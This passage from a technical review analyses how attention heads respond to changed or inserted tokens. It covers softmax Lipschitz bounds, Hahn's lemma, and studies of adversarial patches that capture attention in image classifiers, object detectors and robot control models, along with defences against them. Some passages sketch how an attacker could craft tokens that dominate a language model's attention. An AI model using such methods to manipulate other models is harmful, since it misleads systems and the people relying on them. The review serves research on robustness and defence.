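which is largest, at 1/2, when p_i is 1/2. The matrix is symmetric, so the same limit holds for its columns, and a standard inequality extends it from these two cases to every other p-norm. In the Euclidean norm with more than two tokens, the softmax only approaches 1/2, as two tokens come to share all the weight equally.

Trained models come close to this limit. Nair added small random changes to the attention scores of GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B, a newer language model from Alibaba, on 100 prompts from a test of everyday physical reasoning. The largest ratio of output change to input change was 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3-8B. These are maxima over a very large number of queries, so they give little information about a typical query. A near-tie at the second token of a prompt, which can attend to only two tokens, would be enough to produce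 such a ratio. In an attention bound, replacing a softmax constant of 1 with the sharper one halves the terms for the query and key effects. It doesn't change the term for the value effect or how any term grows with R and n.

Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, replace the constant 1/2 with a limit that depends on the two largest weights, p₁ and p₂. They prove that the norm of the softmax Jacobian is at most

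p₁·(1 − p₁ + p₂).

For the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 from the example with "the cat sat", the new limit is 0.39, while the true norm is 0.37. The simpler limit 2·p₁·(1 − p₁) is 0.45. When ViT-L, a large transformer for images, was given photographs, the new limit was on average 3.5% above the true norm and the simpler limit was 85% above it.

They use this to bound the Jacobian J of a whole head:

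‖J‖ ≤ ‖V‖·(‖P‖ + 2·‖X‖²·‖A‖·m).

P is the table of all attention weights, X is the table of all tokens, and m is the largest norm of the softmax Jacobian over all queries. The first term is the value effect, and its factor ‖P‖ is at most the square root of the total weight that the most attended token receives. This factor is 1 when attention is uniform and reaches its maximum, √n, when every position attends only to the same token. The second term combines the query and key effects. It is zero when each query gives all its weight to a single token, as in the √n case, and small when attention is spread evenly over many tokens.

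The formula can grow in proportion to n, faster than √n, because ‖X‖² can. In practice, the factor m more than offset this growth. On 5,000 images, each cut into 196 patches, the bound was clearly tighter on average than the earlier ones, including Castin and colleagues'. Yudin and colleagues also derive a version without attention weights, ‖V‖·√n·(1 + 2‖A‖R²). For large ‖A‖R², this improves on Castin and colleagues' unmasked theorem by a factor of about √3, though the form with n + 1 in Castin and colleagues' appendix is slightly smaller still.

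If attention weights control steepness, training a model to avoid the steep distributions should make it harder to attack. Yudin and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty on their softmax limit while fine-tuning an image transformer. The penalty pushes each query towards either very concentrated or very even attention. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, an attack that changed each pixel by up to 4/255 left the ordinary model with 13% accuracy and the penalised one with 19%. The penalty reduced accuracy on clean images from 91% to 89%. With a different form of the penalty, accuracy was still 91% on clean images and 15% under the same attack. The penalties also lowered the whole model's local Lipschitz constant.

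The experiment changes attention itself, so it is more informative about attention's role than another bound would be. But the gains are small, and the attack still succeeded on most images. Under a stronger set of attacks limited to 2/255, accuracy rose only from 2.1% to 3.6%. All the attacks made small changes to pixels, and Yudin and colleagues did not test language models.

### Newer language models

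In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) measured the same whole-sequence Jacobian as Castin and colleagues, but in more recent language models. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to reason step by step, then repeated the analysis on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. The Jacobian's norm was above 1 in every layer and grew approximately as √n, faster than the n^(1/4) in BERT.

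They divide the response of attention into a routing part, in which the weights change, and a mixing part, in which the weights stay fixed and the values change. They argue that mixing cannot amplify a change beyond the norm of the value and output matrices because it takes a weighted average, and they attribute all further amplification to routing. The bound on mixing holds for each position separately but not for the norm they measured. When all positions attend to one token, mixing alone amplifies a change in that token by a factor of √n. Their √n could therefore come from widely attended tokens, from routing or from both. Separating these would require the total weight that each token receives, which they do not report.

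The reported entropy of the attention weights was between 40% and 80% of its maximum across heads and layers, so for most queries the weight was far from concentrated on a single token. The limit of very large token norms therefore describes these models poorly. This may be surprising when ‖A‖R² is in the hundreds or more, because scores of that size would put almost all the weight on one token.

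Ordinary tokens produce scores far below the maximum. A score reaches ‖A‖R² only if both tokens point in the directions that A stretches most, and in thousands of dimensions this hardly ever happens by chance. In *Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training*, Emadi (2026) calculates how unlikely it is for 1,024 tokens with random directions. With a probability of at least 99.9999%, no score in any head exceeds 7.4% of the maximum in GPT-2 XL, or 1.8% in the larger Llama-2-70B.

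Emadi found that real tokens in Mistral-7B, another open language model, lie closer than random tokens to the directions that the keys depend on. Their median energy in those directions was 1.5 times that of random tokens, and 3.7 times in the first layer. Scores nevertheless stayed low, and in Llama-2-13B a threshold of 3% of the maximum was still about 65 times higher than necessary. These figures are for ordinary inputs, but an attacker can search for tokens that align with a head's most sensitive directions.

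## How one token can capture an attention head

Most bounds on steepness assume that tokens move a measurable distance in a sequence of fixed length, so they do not cover inserted tokens. The effect of an insertion on a single query is simple enough to calculate exactly.

### One insertion and one query

Take a query that gives the existing tokens the attention scores s_1, …, s_n, and let o be the head's output for that query. A new token arrives with the score s* and the value v*. Each exp(s_i) stays as it was, and exp(s*) joins the sum that divides them all. The new token therefore gets the weight

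w = exp(s*) / (exp(s*) + Σ_i exp(s_i)).

Every old weight shrinks by the factor 1 − w, and the output becomes

o′ = (1 − w)·o + w·v*.

In the example with "the cat sat", suppose we insert a token before "sat" with key (2, 0, 1, 0) and value (−1, 0). Its score with the query of "sat" is 3, so its attention weight is w = 20.09/31.19 = 0.64. The output moves from (0.91, 0.33) to (−0.32, 0.12).

Inserting a token changes the output by w·(v* − o), where w is the new token's attention weight, v* is its value and o is the old output. Since o is a weighted average of the old values and w is below 1, the output cannot move further than the distance from v* to the most distant old value. If every token has norm at most R, this distance is at most 2‖V‖R. This bound does not depend on A, the matrix that combines the query and key matrices and makes attention steep, but a large A makes it easier to bring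 w close to 1. Once the new token has nearly all the weight, the output is nearly equal to v*, and raising the token's score further changes almost nothing.

The old tokens also keep their relative weights. "Cat" drops from 0.67 to 0.24 and "sat" from 0.24 to 0.09, but "cat" still has 2.72 times the weight of "sat". Within this layer, an insertion can take attention away from the old tokens but cannot change which of them gets the most. This assumes that the insertion doesn't change the query or the old keys, which is true in the first layer if one ignores the shift in positions.

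The same formula appears in work on prefix-tuning, which adapts a model to a task by placing trained vectors before the input at each attention layer, without changing the model's weights. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) treats the attention weight on the prefix as a gate between the old output and the new content. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) writes the output for several added vectors as the old output, scaled down, plus a weighted sum of the new values. With one added vector, the old text can affect how far the output moves towards v*, but v* is the same for every query.

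### What changes in later layers

The insertion alters the vectors that the next layer receives, so the old tokens' relative weights can change there. Suppose a query's token enters the second layer with the vector (2, 0), two old tokens have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and scores are plain dot products. The scores are 2 and 0, which give the two old tokens relative weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If an inserted token has captured the first layer and thereby added (0, 3) to all three vectors, the scores become 11 and 12, and the relative weights become 0.27 and 0.73.

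Moving the two keys adds 9 to both scores, which cancels in the softmax, so the whole effect comes from the change in the query. A suffix in a causally masked language model can therefore have the same kind of effect. It leaves the vectors of earlier tokens unchanged, but it can change the query at the final position and therefore which parts of the request that position attends to.

*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves by induction over layers that, with masking, the vectors at positions before a text never depend on it, because those positions cannot attend to it. A prefix therefore contributes the same keys and values whatever text follows. Without masking, as in most vision transformers, the inserted tokens' vectors depend on the rest of the input from the second layer onwards.

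Wang and colleagues tested whether a prefix changes the relative attention weights among the other tokens in real language models. They trained prefixes of 32 vectors for LLaMA2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and took one example from each of two datasets. In the final layer, they removed the attention weights on the prefix and rescaled the rest to sum to one. They report that the prefix had significantly changed the pattern of the remaining weights. A prefix cannot change these relative weights in the layer where it sits, so the change must have built up through earlier layers. Heatmaps of so few examples do not show how large the effect usually is, but they do show that the single-layer limit does not carry over to deep models.

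### The score a new token needs

Rearranging the formula for w gives

log(w / (1 − w)) = s* − log Σ_i exp(s_i).

Suppose there are 1,000 old tokens with equal scores. The last term is then their common score plus log 1,000 (about 6.9). One new token needs a score 6.9 higher than theirs to get half the weight, and 11.5 higher to get 99%. If m new tokens have equal scores, the advantage each one needs falls by log m, so twenty tokens need an advantage of only 3.9 each to get half the weight together.

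| Score advantage | Weight of one new token | Total weight of twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 3.9 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 6.9 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 8.5 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 11.5 | 0.99 | 0.9995 |

Doubling the number of old tokens adds 0.69 to the score advantage a new token needs to take half the attention weight. Unequal scores among the old tokens can matter more. If one of 1,000 old tokens scores 10 points above the rest, it has 96% of the weight, and a new token needs an advantage of 10.04 over the other old tokens to take half.

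Whether a token can reach such scores depends on the length of queries and keys. Suppose each has 64 entries of about unit variance, the case for which Vaswani and colleagues chose their divisor, which is 8 here. Both vectors then have a length of about 8, and their score after division is 8 times the cosine of the angle between them. Against 1,000 tokens with scores of zero, a perfectly aligned key gets 75% of the weight, and no key of that length can get 99%. Twenty keys can together get half the weight if each has a cosine of 0.49. A single token therefore needs a key closely aligned with the query to capture the head, and to get more than 75% of the weight here, it also needs a longer query or key.

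The table shows why the slope of the attention weight at the original input is a poor predictor of capture. A token with a weight of 0.001 initially gains about 0.001 in weight per point of score. Extrapolating this slope over 6.9 points predicts a weight of 0.008, but the true weight is 0.50, because the weight grows almost exponentially until it reaches a substantial share of the total.

### One key against many queries

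To capture a head, the token must receive most of the attention from many queries at once. Moving the token's key by δ changes query i's score for it by q_i·δ/√d_k. If the head has the queries (1, 0) and (−1, 0), any movement that raises one score lowers the other. In general, if some weighted average of the queries is zero, the same average of their score changes is also zero, so no movement can raise every score. If all the queries lie near (5, 0), moving the key in the positive direction along the first axis raises every score.

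Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, studied when one key can draw almost all the attention from nearly every query. Their tokens were random, with entries of mean μ and variance 1. The key matrix multiplied each token by a number c, and the query matrix by −c. An attacker could change each entry of one token by up to ε, and succeeded if at least 95% of the queries gave that token an attention weight of 0.99 or more. The attack needed a smaller ε when the projection weights were larger, when there were more dimensions, and when the mean was larger. A larger mean separated the queries and keys into two clusters.

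A short calculation accounts for all three conditions. Subtracting ε from every entry of the token raises query i's score for it by

c²·ε·(μ·√d_k + z_i),

where z_i is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1 that differs between queries. If μ is zero, about half the queries gain and half lose. If μ is 1 and keys have 64 entries, the bracket is 8 plus or minus about 1, so practically every query gains.

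The condition on dimension comes partly from how Lovisotto and colleagues measure the change. Altering d_k entries by ε each moves the token by a distance of ε·√d_k, which grows with the dimension. If this distance is instead fixed at r, the gain is c²·r·(μ + z_i/√d_k). More dimensions then make the gain more uniform across queries but do not increase its average.

Trained image models meet the conditions to some degree. Their keys have many entries by design. Learned offsets in the normalisation layers and separate biases for queries and keys can push the two clusters apart. Training also increases the largest singular value of the product of the query and key matrices. This value is the norm of A before division by √d_k.

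| Layer | ViT-B and DeiT-B, random weights | ViT-B, trained | DeiT-B, trained | DETR, random weights | DETR, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 61.0 | 175.3 | 1.27 | 7.9 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 11.8 | 54.2 | 1.25 | 15.4 |
| 6 | 1.21 | 4.8 | 28.7 | 1.26 | 29.3 |

ViT and DeiT are two families of image classifiers with the same basic architecture but different training, and DETR is an object detector. Judging by the table, capture should be easier after training, but singular values do not predict which trained model is most vulnerable. DeiT-B has larger singular values than ViT-B in all six layers that Lovisotto and colleagues list, yet it withstood their attack better.

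### Why ordinary attacks overlook the weights

An attacker usually alters an image step by step, following the gradient of the classification error. An attention head multiplies attention weights by values, so by the product rule its gradient has two parts, one from changes in the weights and one from changes in the values. Lovisotto and colleagues compared the two parts entry by entry on ordinary images. In the first eight layers of six ViT and DeiT models, the weight part was typically 3% to 8% as large as the value part. In the last layer, it was 10% to 47% as large.

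An attack that follows the gradient mostly alters what the token passes on and barely changes its attention weight. Lovisotto and colleagues attribute this to the softmax, whose slope is small when weights are close to zero or one. This also makes the local Lipschitz constant an unreliable warning sign. It comes from the same derivatives, so it can be modest at an image where a larger change would capture the head.

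To get round the problem, they gave the attacker a second objective, the average score between all queries and the key of the token under attack, because scores do not flatten out as weights do. They rescaled queries and keys in each head to an average length of 1 and combined the heads and layers with a smooth maximum, so that the attack could concentrate on the most vulnerable ones. Another version of the objective uses only the query of the class token, an extra token from which the model computes its answer.

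The attack depended on rescaling. Without it, ViT-B kept about 80% accuracy under attack, close to its normal 85%. Lovisotto and colleagues say this is probably because scores from different heads were not comparable. Raising scores somewhere in the network is therefore not enough for a successful attack.

### The test on image classifiers

In these experiments, the attacker could fill one square of 16 × 16 pixels in the top left corner of an image with any colours. The classifiers split images into squares of this size, so the attacker controlled one token. The attack replaced a token instead of inserting one, but the arithmetic is nearly the same. Removing a token of weight p multiplies the other weights by 1/(1 − p), and the new token then affects them as an insertion would. In a model with 197 tokens, p averages about 0.005.

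The attacker knew the whole model and took 250 optimisation steps on each of 1,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The table gives the percentage of images each model still classified correctly. Both attacks use momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next.

| Model | No attack | Ordinary objective | With class-token attention objective |
|---|---|---|---|
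| ResNet50 | 80.6 | 49.0 | not applicable |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B-384 | 86.4 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B-384 | 82.0 | 41.7 | 40.6 |

ResNet50 is a convolutional network, so it has no attention to target. The models marked 384 take larger images, and the altered square covers 0.17% of each image. ViT-B-384 has 577 tokens at that size, and altering one of them reduced its accuracy to 1.9%.

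The ordinary objective alone produced most of that fall, reducing accuracy to 13.2%. Part of the attention objective's further gain may come from making optimisation easier. Without momentum, the ordinary attack left ViT-B-384 at 31.2% accuracy. Adding the attention objective lowered this to 13.0%, and adding momentum instead lowered it to 13.2%. Patches optimised with the ordinary objective alone may also capture attention, as conventional patches did in concurrent work by Gu, Tresp and Qin that Lovisotto and colleagues cite.

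The comparison with ResNet50 depends on where the patch sits. When Lovisotto and colleagues moved it to the centre of the image, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 31.1%, while most of the transformers changed little. DeiT-B-384 was then more robust than ResNet50, with at least 42% accuracy under every version of the attack. Attention can reach a token in the corner as easily as one in the middle, whereas a convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels first. The attention account therefore predicts that the patch's location should matter little to a transformer. This is a more specific prediction than low accuracy, which any steep network could produce.

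*Patch-Fool* (2022), which appeared at about the same time, also found vision transformers more vulnerable than convolutional networks to its attack. It concluded that which architecture is more vulnerable depends on how densely and how strongly an attack changes each patch. The Patch-Fool objective rewards high attention weights instead of high scores. In Lovisotto and colleagues' reconstruction, the attack left ViT-B-384 with 47.8% accuracy, which is consistent with small softmax gradients weakening attacks on the weights.

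Attention objectives helped less when the attacker wanted one particular wrong answer. They raised the success rate only from 42.7% to 43.6% for ViT-B and slightly lowered it for ViT-B-384. Lovisotto and colleagues suspect that the two objectives needed different relative weights. Another possible reason is that, in the formula for one query, a high w is enough to remove the old content, but producing a specific answer also requires a suitable v*, which the attention objective does not help to find.

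### The test on an object detector

DETR gives a cleaner test, because Lovisotto and colleagues also tried an attack on it that ignored the model's output. In DETR, a convolutional network turns the image into a grid of vectors, which a transformer processes as tokens. The attack placed a patch of 64 × 64 pixels near the top left corner, covering less than 0.64% of the image. The patch was designed only to raise the scores of one token in the first transformer layer.

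The results are mean average precision over 100 images. This measures detection quality, and a perfect score is 100. R50 and R101 are convolutional networks with 50 and 101 layers, and DC5 marks versions with a finer grid. For the last column, Lovisotto and colleagues replaced the one targeted token with its counterpart from the clean image and kept the rest of the attack.

| Model | No attack | Ordinary objective | First-layer attention only | Attention only, token restored |
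|---|---|---|---|---|
| R50 | 53.0 | 34.9 | 29.5 | 52.1 |
| DC5-R50 | 54.3 | 17.7 | 15.0 | 53.5 |
| R101 | 54.4 | 31.8 | 2.1 | 50.7 |
| DC5-R101 | 56.7 | 34.7 | 10.2 | 57.1 |

Drawing attention to one token in one layer suppressed almost all detections on R101. The score excluded boxes that mostly overlapped the patch, so the attack had suppressed detections elsewhere in the image. Restoring that token recovered nearly all the lost precision. After an ordinary attack on the same model, restoring the token raised precision only from 31.8 to 33.4, so those patches lowered precision in other ways.

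This result is the strongest evidence in the paper that capture can cause a failure rather than just accompany one. It does not isolate the effect of the attention weight, because restoring a token restores both its key and its value. However, the attack did not optimise the value, so the harm must have begun with the attention scores.

The effect varied widely between models. On R50, precision stayed at 29.5, only slightly lower than under the ordinary objective. With a smaller patch of 48 × 48 pixels, the attention-only attack did no better than the ordinary one on R50 and worse on DC5-R50. Lovisotto and colleagues chose the first layer because they expected large activations from the convolutional network to make it fragile. Large activations would be consistent with the earlier bounds, which depend on token length, and would also explain how capture succeeded in the layer where DETR's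 trained weights have their smallest singular value.

### Later work on images and robots

Later results show that a model's vulnerability depends on more than its use of dot-product attention. *Vision Transformers* (2025) reports attacks with realistic patches on four transformers fine-tuned to recognise people. All four have the same nominal size and cut images into squares 16 pixels wide, but the attacks succeeded 40% of the time against one and 99.97% against another. The models differed in their pre-training data and methods, which the authors think strongly influence resilience.

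Training may affect how a model spreads its attention. *PatchGuard* (2025) sorted brain scans into five groups by how many tokens each token attended to in the last layer of a vision transformer. Attacks did less harm to the groups with broader attention, before and after adversarial training. The value route offers a simple explanation. If a query divides its weight equally among m tokens, an attacker who can alter all of them needs a change with √m times the norm to move the output as far as when one token has all the weight. Scans with broad attention may differ in other ways, so the grouping does not prove that breadth itself protects them.

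Attention capture has since been used to attack robots. A vision-language-action model controls a robot's movements based on camera images and a written instruction, and an attacker can place a printed patch in the camera's view. Some attacks optimise the patch only to cause errors in movement. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) reports that one of these attacks splits the model's attention between the robot's real arm and the patch, whereas its own patch draws attention away from the arm completely. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses an attack that maximises the attention the patch receives from the tokens that control movement, and defends against it by retraining the visual encoder.

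Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, measured how much such an objective contributes. They optimised a single patch on one robot model, OpenVLA-7B, then used it to attack other models without access to their internals. In simulation, one of these models' task completion rate fell from 98.25% to 5.75%. Their method combines an objective for attention capture, objectives that push the visual features of the patched image away from those of the clean one, and several other components. They removed these in turn and tested the resulting patches on a second model.

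| Patch | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 97.00 |
| Full method | 61.50 |
| Without the attention objective | 62.50 |
| Without the feature objectives | 85.75 |

Each figure is based on 400 attempts, so removing the attention objective made a difference of four attempts. Removing the feature objectives eliminated most of the attack's strength. This favours the smoothness account, in which the size of the change in the internal representation matters, not which component causes it. But a patch may capture attention even if its objective doesn't reward doing so, and the visual encoder that produces the features is itself a transformer. The experiment shows that rewarding capture in the language part of the model adds little when the attack must transfer to another model.

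Defenders can use the same signal to find a patch. *STRAP-ViT* (2026), a defence for image classifiers, describes a patch as raising attention towards its own token, which steers the class token. In *RECLAIM*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to robots without retraining the model. Their system looks for regions that receive persistent attention and discounts attention explained by the robot's arm and gripper. It tries several local edits, such as blurring a region or filling it in from its surroundings, and favours those that most reduce the attention on that region and the uncertainty in the model's next movement.

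A patch attack on OpenVLA reduced the undefended robot's task completion from 68.75% to zero, and the defence restored it to 52.9%. When Zhu and colleagues shuffled the patch's pixels, the undefended robot completed 69.6% of its tasks, so the harm came from the patch's pattern rather than the area it covered. A version of the defence that greyed out every suspicious region without comparing edits reached only 7.1%, which suggests that high attention alone is a poor guide to where the patch is.

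The defence roughly doubled the average time per decision and, on clean images, reduced completion of long tasks from 50% to 30%. With NORA, a second robot model, it raised completion under attack only from 37.1% to 40.1%, compared with 61.3% without an attack. Editing a region removes both its content and the attention it draws, so the recovery doesn't show which of the two caused the failures. Zhu and colleagues also used patches made in advance, and an attacker who knew of the defence could look for a patch that still causes failures while drawing less attention.

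## What limits the influence of a few tokens

An attention head outputs a weighted average of the tokens it reads, so a few tokens may not be able to control its output. If an input has a million tokens with similar weights, each contributes about a millionth of the average. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, used this idea to prove a theorem about transformers with any number of heads and layers.

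### Hahn's lemma

Hahn proves that replacing one token in an n-token input to a transformer without masking changes the final layer's vector at the last position by at most a constant divided by n, or O(1/n), provided the replaced token is not itself at the last position. The constant depends on the model's weights and number of layers, but not on n.

The proof starts from the fact that no score in a given model exceeds some number B in absolute value, because all token vectors have limited length. A token gets the most attention weight when its own score is B and all the others are −B, so its weight is at most

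e^B / (e^B + (n − 1)·e^(−B)) = e^(2B) / (e^(2B) + n − 1).

For a fixed B, this shrinks like 1/n. In the first layer, exchanging a token can greatly change the output at its own position. Every other position gives the token an attention weight of O(1/n), so the outputs there change by O(1/n). In the second layer, the last position averages one vector that has changed a lot, with a weight of O(1/n), and many vectors that have each changed by O(1/n). The average therefore also changes by O(1/n), and the feed-forward block multiplies this change by at most its Lipschitz constant. The same reasoning applies to later layers. Hahn's proof leaves out the shifts in the attention weights, but including them changes only the constant.

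A recurrent network, which reads tokens one at a time and updates a memory, has no such limit. It can track whether the number of 1s in a string of bits is even, so flipping any one bit flips the final memory, however long the string is. Hahn shows that a transformer's predictions on this task, called parity, approach chance as strings get longer. The proof also works for convolutional networks that average over all positions, so the limit comes from averaging at a fixed depth and isn't specific to attention.

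Causal masking weakens the limit slightly. The second token of a text attends to only two tokens, so replacing the first can change the second's vector a lot. After one layer, replacing an early token changes the vector at position j by up to a constant divided by j. The next layer averages these changes, which gives a change of order log n / n at the last of n positions. Each further layer adds at most another factor of log n, so the effect still vanishes as n grows.

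A small change in the output can still reverse a decision if the margin is small. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) presents a hand-constructed two-layer transformer that solves parity at every length n. Its final score is positive when the number of 1s is odd and negative when it is even. The size of that score falls as 1/n² when n is even, so the margin shrinks as the input grows, but the answer remains correct. Hahn's lemma limits how far one token can move the output, and whether that is enough to reverse the decision depends on the margin, as in the smoothness account.

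Hahn's paper also proves a theorem about hard attention, in which each query attends only to the token with the highest score. For any transformer of this kind, one can fix a small share of the input symbols, say 1%, so that the output depends on only a bounded number of the rest, however long the input is. The proof works layer by layer, choosing symbols that attract the highest scores from many heads at once, which Hahn describes as capturing the transformer's attention. The theorem needs no assumption about the size of the weights, but the number of fixed symbols grows with the length of the input, so it doesn't cover a handful of tokens in a very long text.

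Softmax attention can behave like an even average or like hard attention, depending on how large the scores are.

### Score size against input length

The formula from Hahn's proof gives the largest attention weight a single token can get:

| Scores between −B and B | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = 1 | 6.9% | 0.7% | 0.0007% |
| B = 2 | 36% | 5.2% | 0.005% |
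| B = 5 | 99.6% | 95.7% | 2.2% |
| B = 10 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99.8% |

The weight can exceed one half once B is above ½·log(n − 1), which is 3.5 for a thousand tokens and 6.9 for a million. Input length must grow exponentially to offset a steady increase in scores. Hahn's lemma is consistent with capture because the lemma holds B fixed and lets n grow, whereas capture occurs at a fixed n when B is large enough.

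These figures are upper limits, because they assume that every other token has the lowest possible score. In the earlier example of a head whose queries and keys have 64 entries of unit variance, scores reach about 8. In an input of a million tokens, a perfectly aligned key gets 90% of the weight if all the others score −8, but only 0.3% if they score zero. An attacker who cannot change the rest of the text then needs many added tokens, or a head with longer queries and keys.

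Hahn's bound for a whole network is much looser than the bound for one weight because its constant grows exponentially with depth. For a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, scores between −2 and 2, and feed-forward blocks with a Lipschitz constant of 1, Hahn's bound on the change at the last position falls below the size of the original change only when the input has about 10⁶² tokens. Hahn notes that the results are asymptotic and that, for any fixed maximum length, one can construct a transformer that solves parity perfectly.

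Chiang and Cholak remove the limit by multiplying every score by log n. This turns exp(s) into n^s, so the same score advantage has more effect in a longer input. Their example task is to report whether a string begins with a 1. Suppose a head gives the first token a score of 1 and all other tokens a score of 0. With ordinary attention, the first token's weight is e/(e + n − 1), or 0.3% for a thousand tokens. With the log n factor, it is n/(2n − 1), which is just over one half at any length. The lemma no longer applies, because the scores now grow with the input's length.

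Scaling the attention scores also helped in training. Ordinary transformers trained on strings of 10 bits did barely better than guessing on strings of 1,000, while those with scaled scores reached perfect accuracy for every training length tried. In English-to-Vietnamese translation, Chiang and Cholak trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones. Scaling raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 11.4 to 12.4. Scaling made no significant difference when training and test sentences had the same mix of lengths.

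A model can also learn large scores without an explicit factor of log n. Chiang and Cholak analyse a simple transformer for the first-bit task and find that it is correct on every string of length n only if the first token's score advantage exceeds about log n. They suggest that training on strings up to some length produces scores just large enough for that length. By the same reasoning, a language model that can find one relevant fact in a long document probably has heads that score the relevant tokens high enough to outweigh the many others. An attacker can exploit those heads by finding a string that scores equally high.

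The lemma also does not apply when layer normalisation omits the small constant ε, because the normalisation is then not Lipschitz. Chiang and Cholak use this to make their parity transformer arbitrarily confident at any input length. With a positive ε, as in practical models, the lemma applies again. In their tests, normalisation with a positive ε made the model more confident, but its predictions still approached chance as strings grew longer.

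### Average and worst-case sensitivity

The influence of one token also depends on the text around it. For a yes-or-no function of n bits, the sensitivity at a string is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped alone. Average sensitivity is the mean over all strings. The table compares three functions on strings of 1,001 bits.

| Function | Average sensitivity | Highest sensitivity |
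|---|---|---|
| Parity (is the number of 1s even?) | 1,001 | 1,001 |
| Majority (are there more 1s than 0s?) | 25 | 501 |
| First bit | 1 | 1 |

For majority, a single flip can change the answer on only 5% of strings, those where the count is as close as possible. On each of these strings, any one of 501 flips changes it. Someone who tests random strings will usually find majority very stable, but an attacker who can choose the string will pick one of the 5%.

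Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain why transformers tend to learn functions with low average sensitivity. They shift all of a model's weights by a small random vector and calculate the mean squared change in its output over random strings. A large change means that the model sits in a sharp minimum, a narrow valley of the training loss that is hard to reach in small steps. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, they prove that for long inputs this change is at least

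(average sensitivity) / 2n,

minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of entries per token. This holds however small the random shift is. For outputs of exactly −1 or 1, the 2 disappears, so the bound for parity is close to 1. An arbitrarily small disturbance of the weights therefore ruins a parity transformer on sufficiently long strings. When Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness increased with length for parity. For majority and the first bit it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly increased.

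The theorem restricts only functions whose average sensitivity grows in proportion to n, and capture doesn't require such a function. A function that outputs only the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1, so the bound goes to zero as n grows, and transformers learn this function easily. The bias against functions in which a large share of the tokens matter individually therefore doesn't prevent one particular token from deciding a model's answer.

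Hahn and Rofin also derive separate bounds for typical and worst-case inputs. Earlier bounds on sensitivity contain a factor that grows exponentially with the norm of the product of the query and key matrices in the first layer. Hahn and Rofin replace this factor with log n for all but a fraction H/n² of strings, where H is the number of heads. Roughly, if many bits would get high attention scores when flipped, then about half of the bits at those positions in a random string already have the high-scoring value, and a newly flipped bit must share the attention weight with them. Strings in which none of those bits has the high-scoring value are very rare, but an attacker can search for one. Exponential factors remain for the later layers, and any bound that covers every input must keep the first layer's factor.

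In experiments on small networks, transformers mostly show the bias towards low sensitivity. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) found that when weights were drawn uniformly at random, far more transformers than LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, had very low sensitivity. With the usual initial weights, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on part of the input–output table of random functions of ten bits. The functions the models learned were less sensitive on average than the true ones. But in one experiment with noisy data in *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), transformers and LSTMs both approached the best achievable accuracy, with no clear difference in sensitivity.

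All these experiments used short strings of bits and averaged over unoptimised changes. A language model could have low sensitivity by this measure and still respond strongly to a few of the enormous number of strings an attacker can try.

### An insertion as a movement of mass

Hahn's lemma concerns replacing a token, which keeps the input length fixed. *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes, 2020) uses a distance that also covers insertions. It treats a sequence of n tokens as a distribution with mass 1/n on each, as Castin and colleagues later did. Inserting a token x* lowers each old token's mass from 1/n to 1/(n + 1) and moves a total mass of 1/(n + 1) to x*.

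They measure changes by the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance that the mass has to travel. The size of an insertion is then exactly

(average distance from x* to the old tokens) / (n + 1).

By this measure, one token inserted among a thousand is a very small change. The same insertion is larger under the squared version that Castin and colleagues use, where its size is proportional to 1/√(n + 1).

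Vuckovic and colleagues prove that, for a fixed query and bounded inputs, an attention head's outputs on two texts differ by at most a constant times the Wasserstein-1 distance between the texts, even if their lengths differ. The constant includes the maximum slope of exp(score) divided by the minimum value of exp(score). If the query's scores can range from −B to B, this ratio includes a factor of e^B/e^(−B) = e^(2B).

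This factor soon outweighs the 1/(n + 1). Their constant also includes the number of entries per token, which can be dropped because two averages are never further apart than the distributions they come from. Even without it, the bound for an insertion far from the old tokens is at least 4B·e^(2B)/(n + 1) times the largest distance between any two values. The output can never change by more than that distance. For B = 2 and a thousand tokens, the multiple is 0.44, while the true maximum weight is about 0.05. For B = 10 and a million tokens, the multiple is about 19,000, so the bound gives no information.

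Castin and colleagues' exponential bound has the same weakness, with ‖A‖R² in place of B, and its exponential factor is even larger for GPT-2 and BERT. The bound also compares the outputs at all positions together, so a change at only the final position is scaled by 1/√n.

Their bound for masked attention doesn't limit the effect of any insertion, because the distance it uses is infinite unless both sequences have the same mass at every position. Inserting even one token into a sequence of n tokens changes the mass at each of the first n positions from 1/n to 1/(n + 1).

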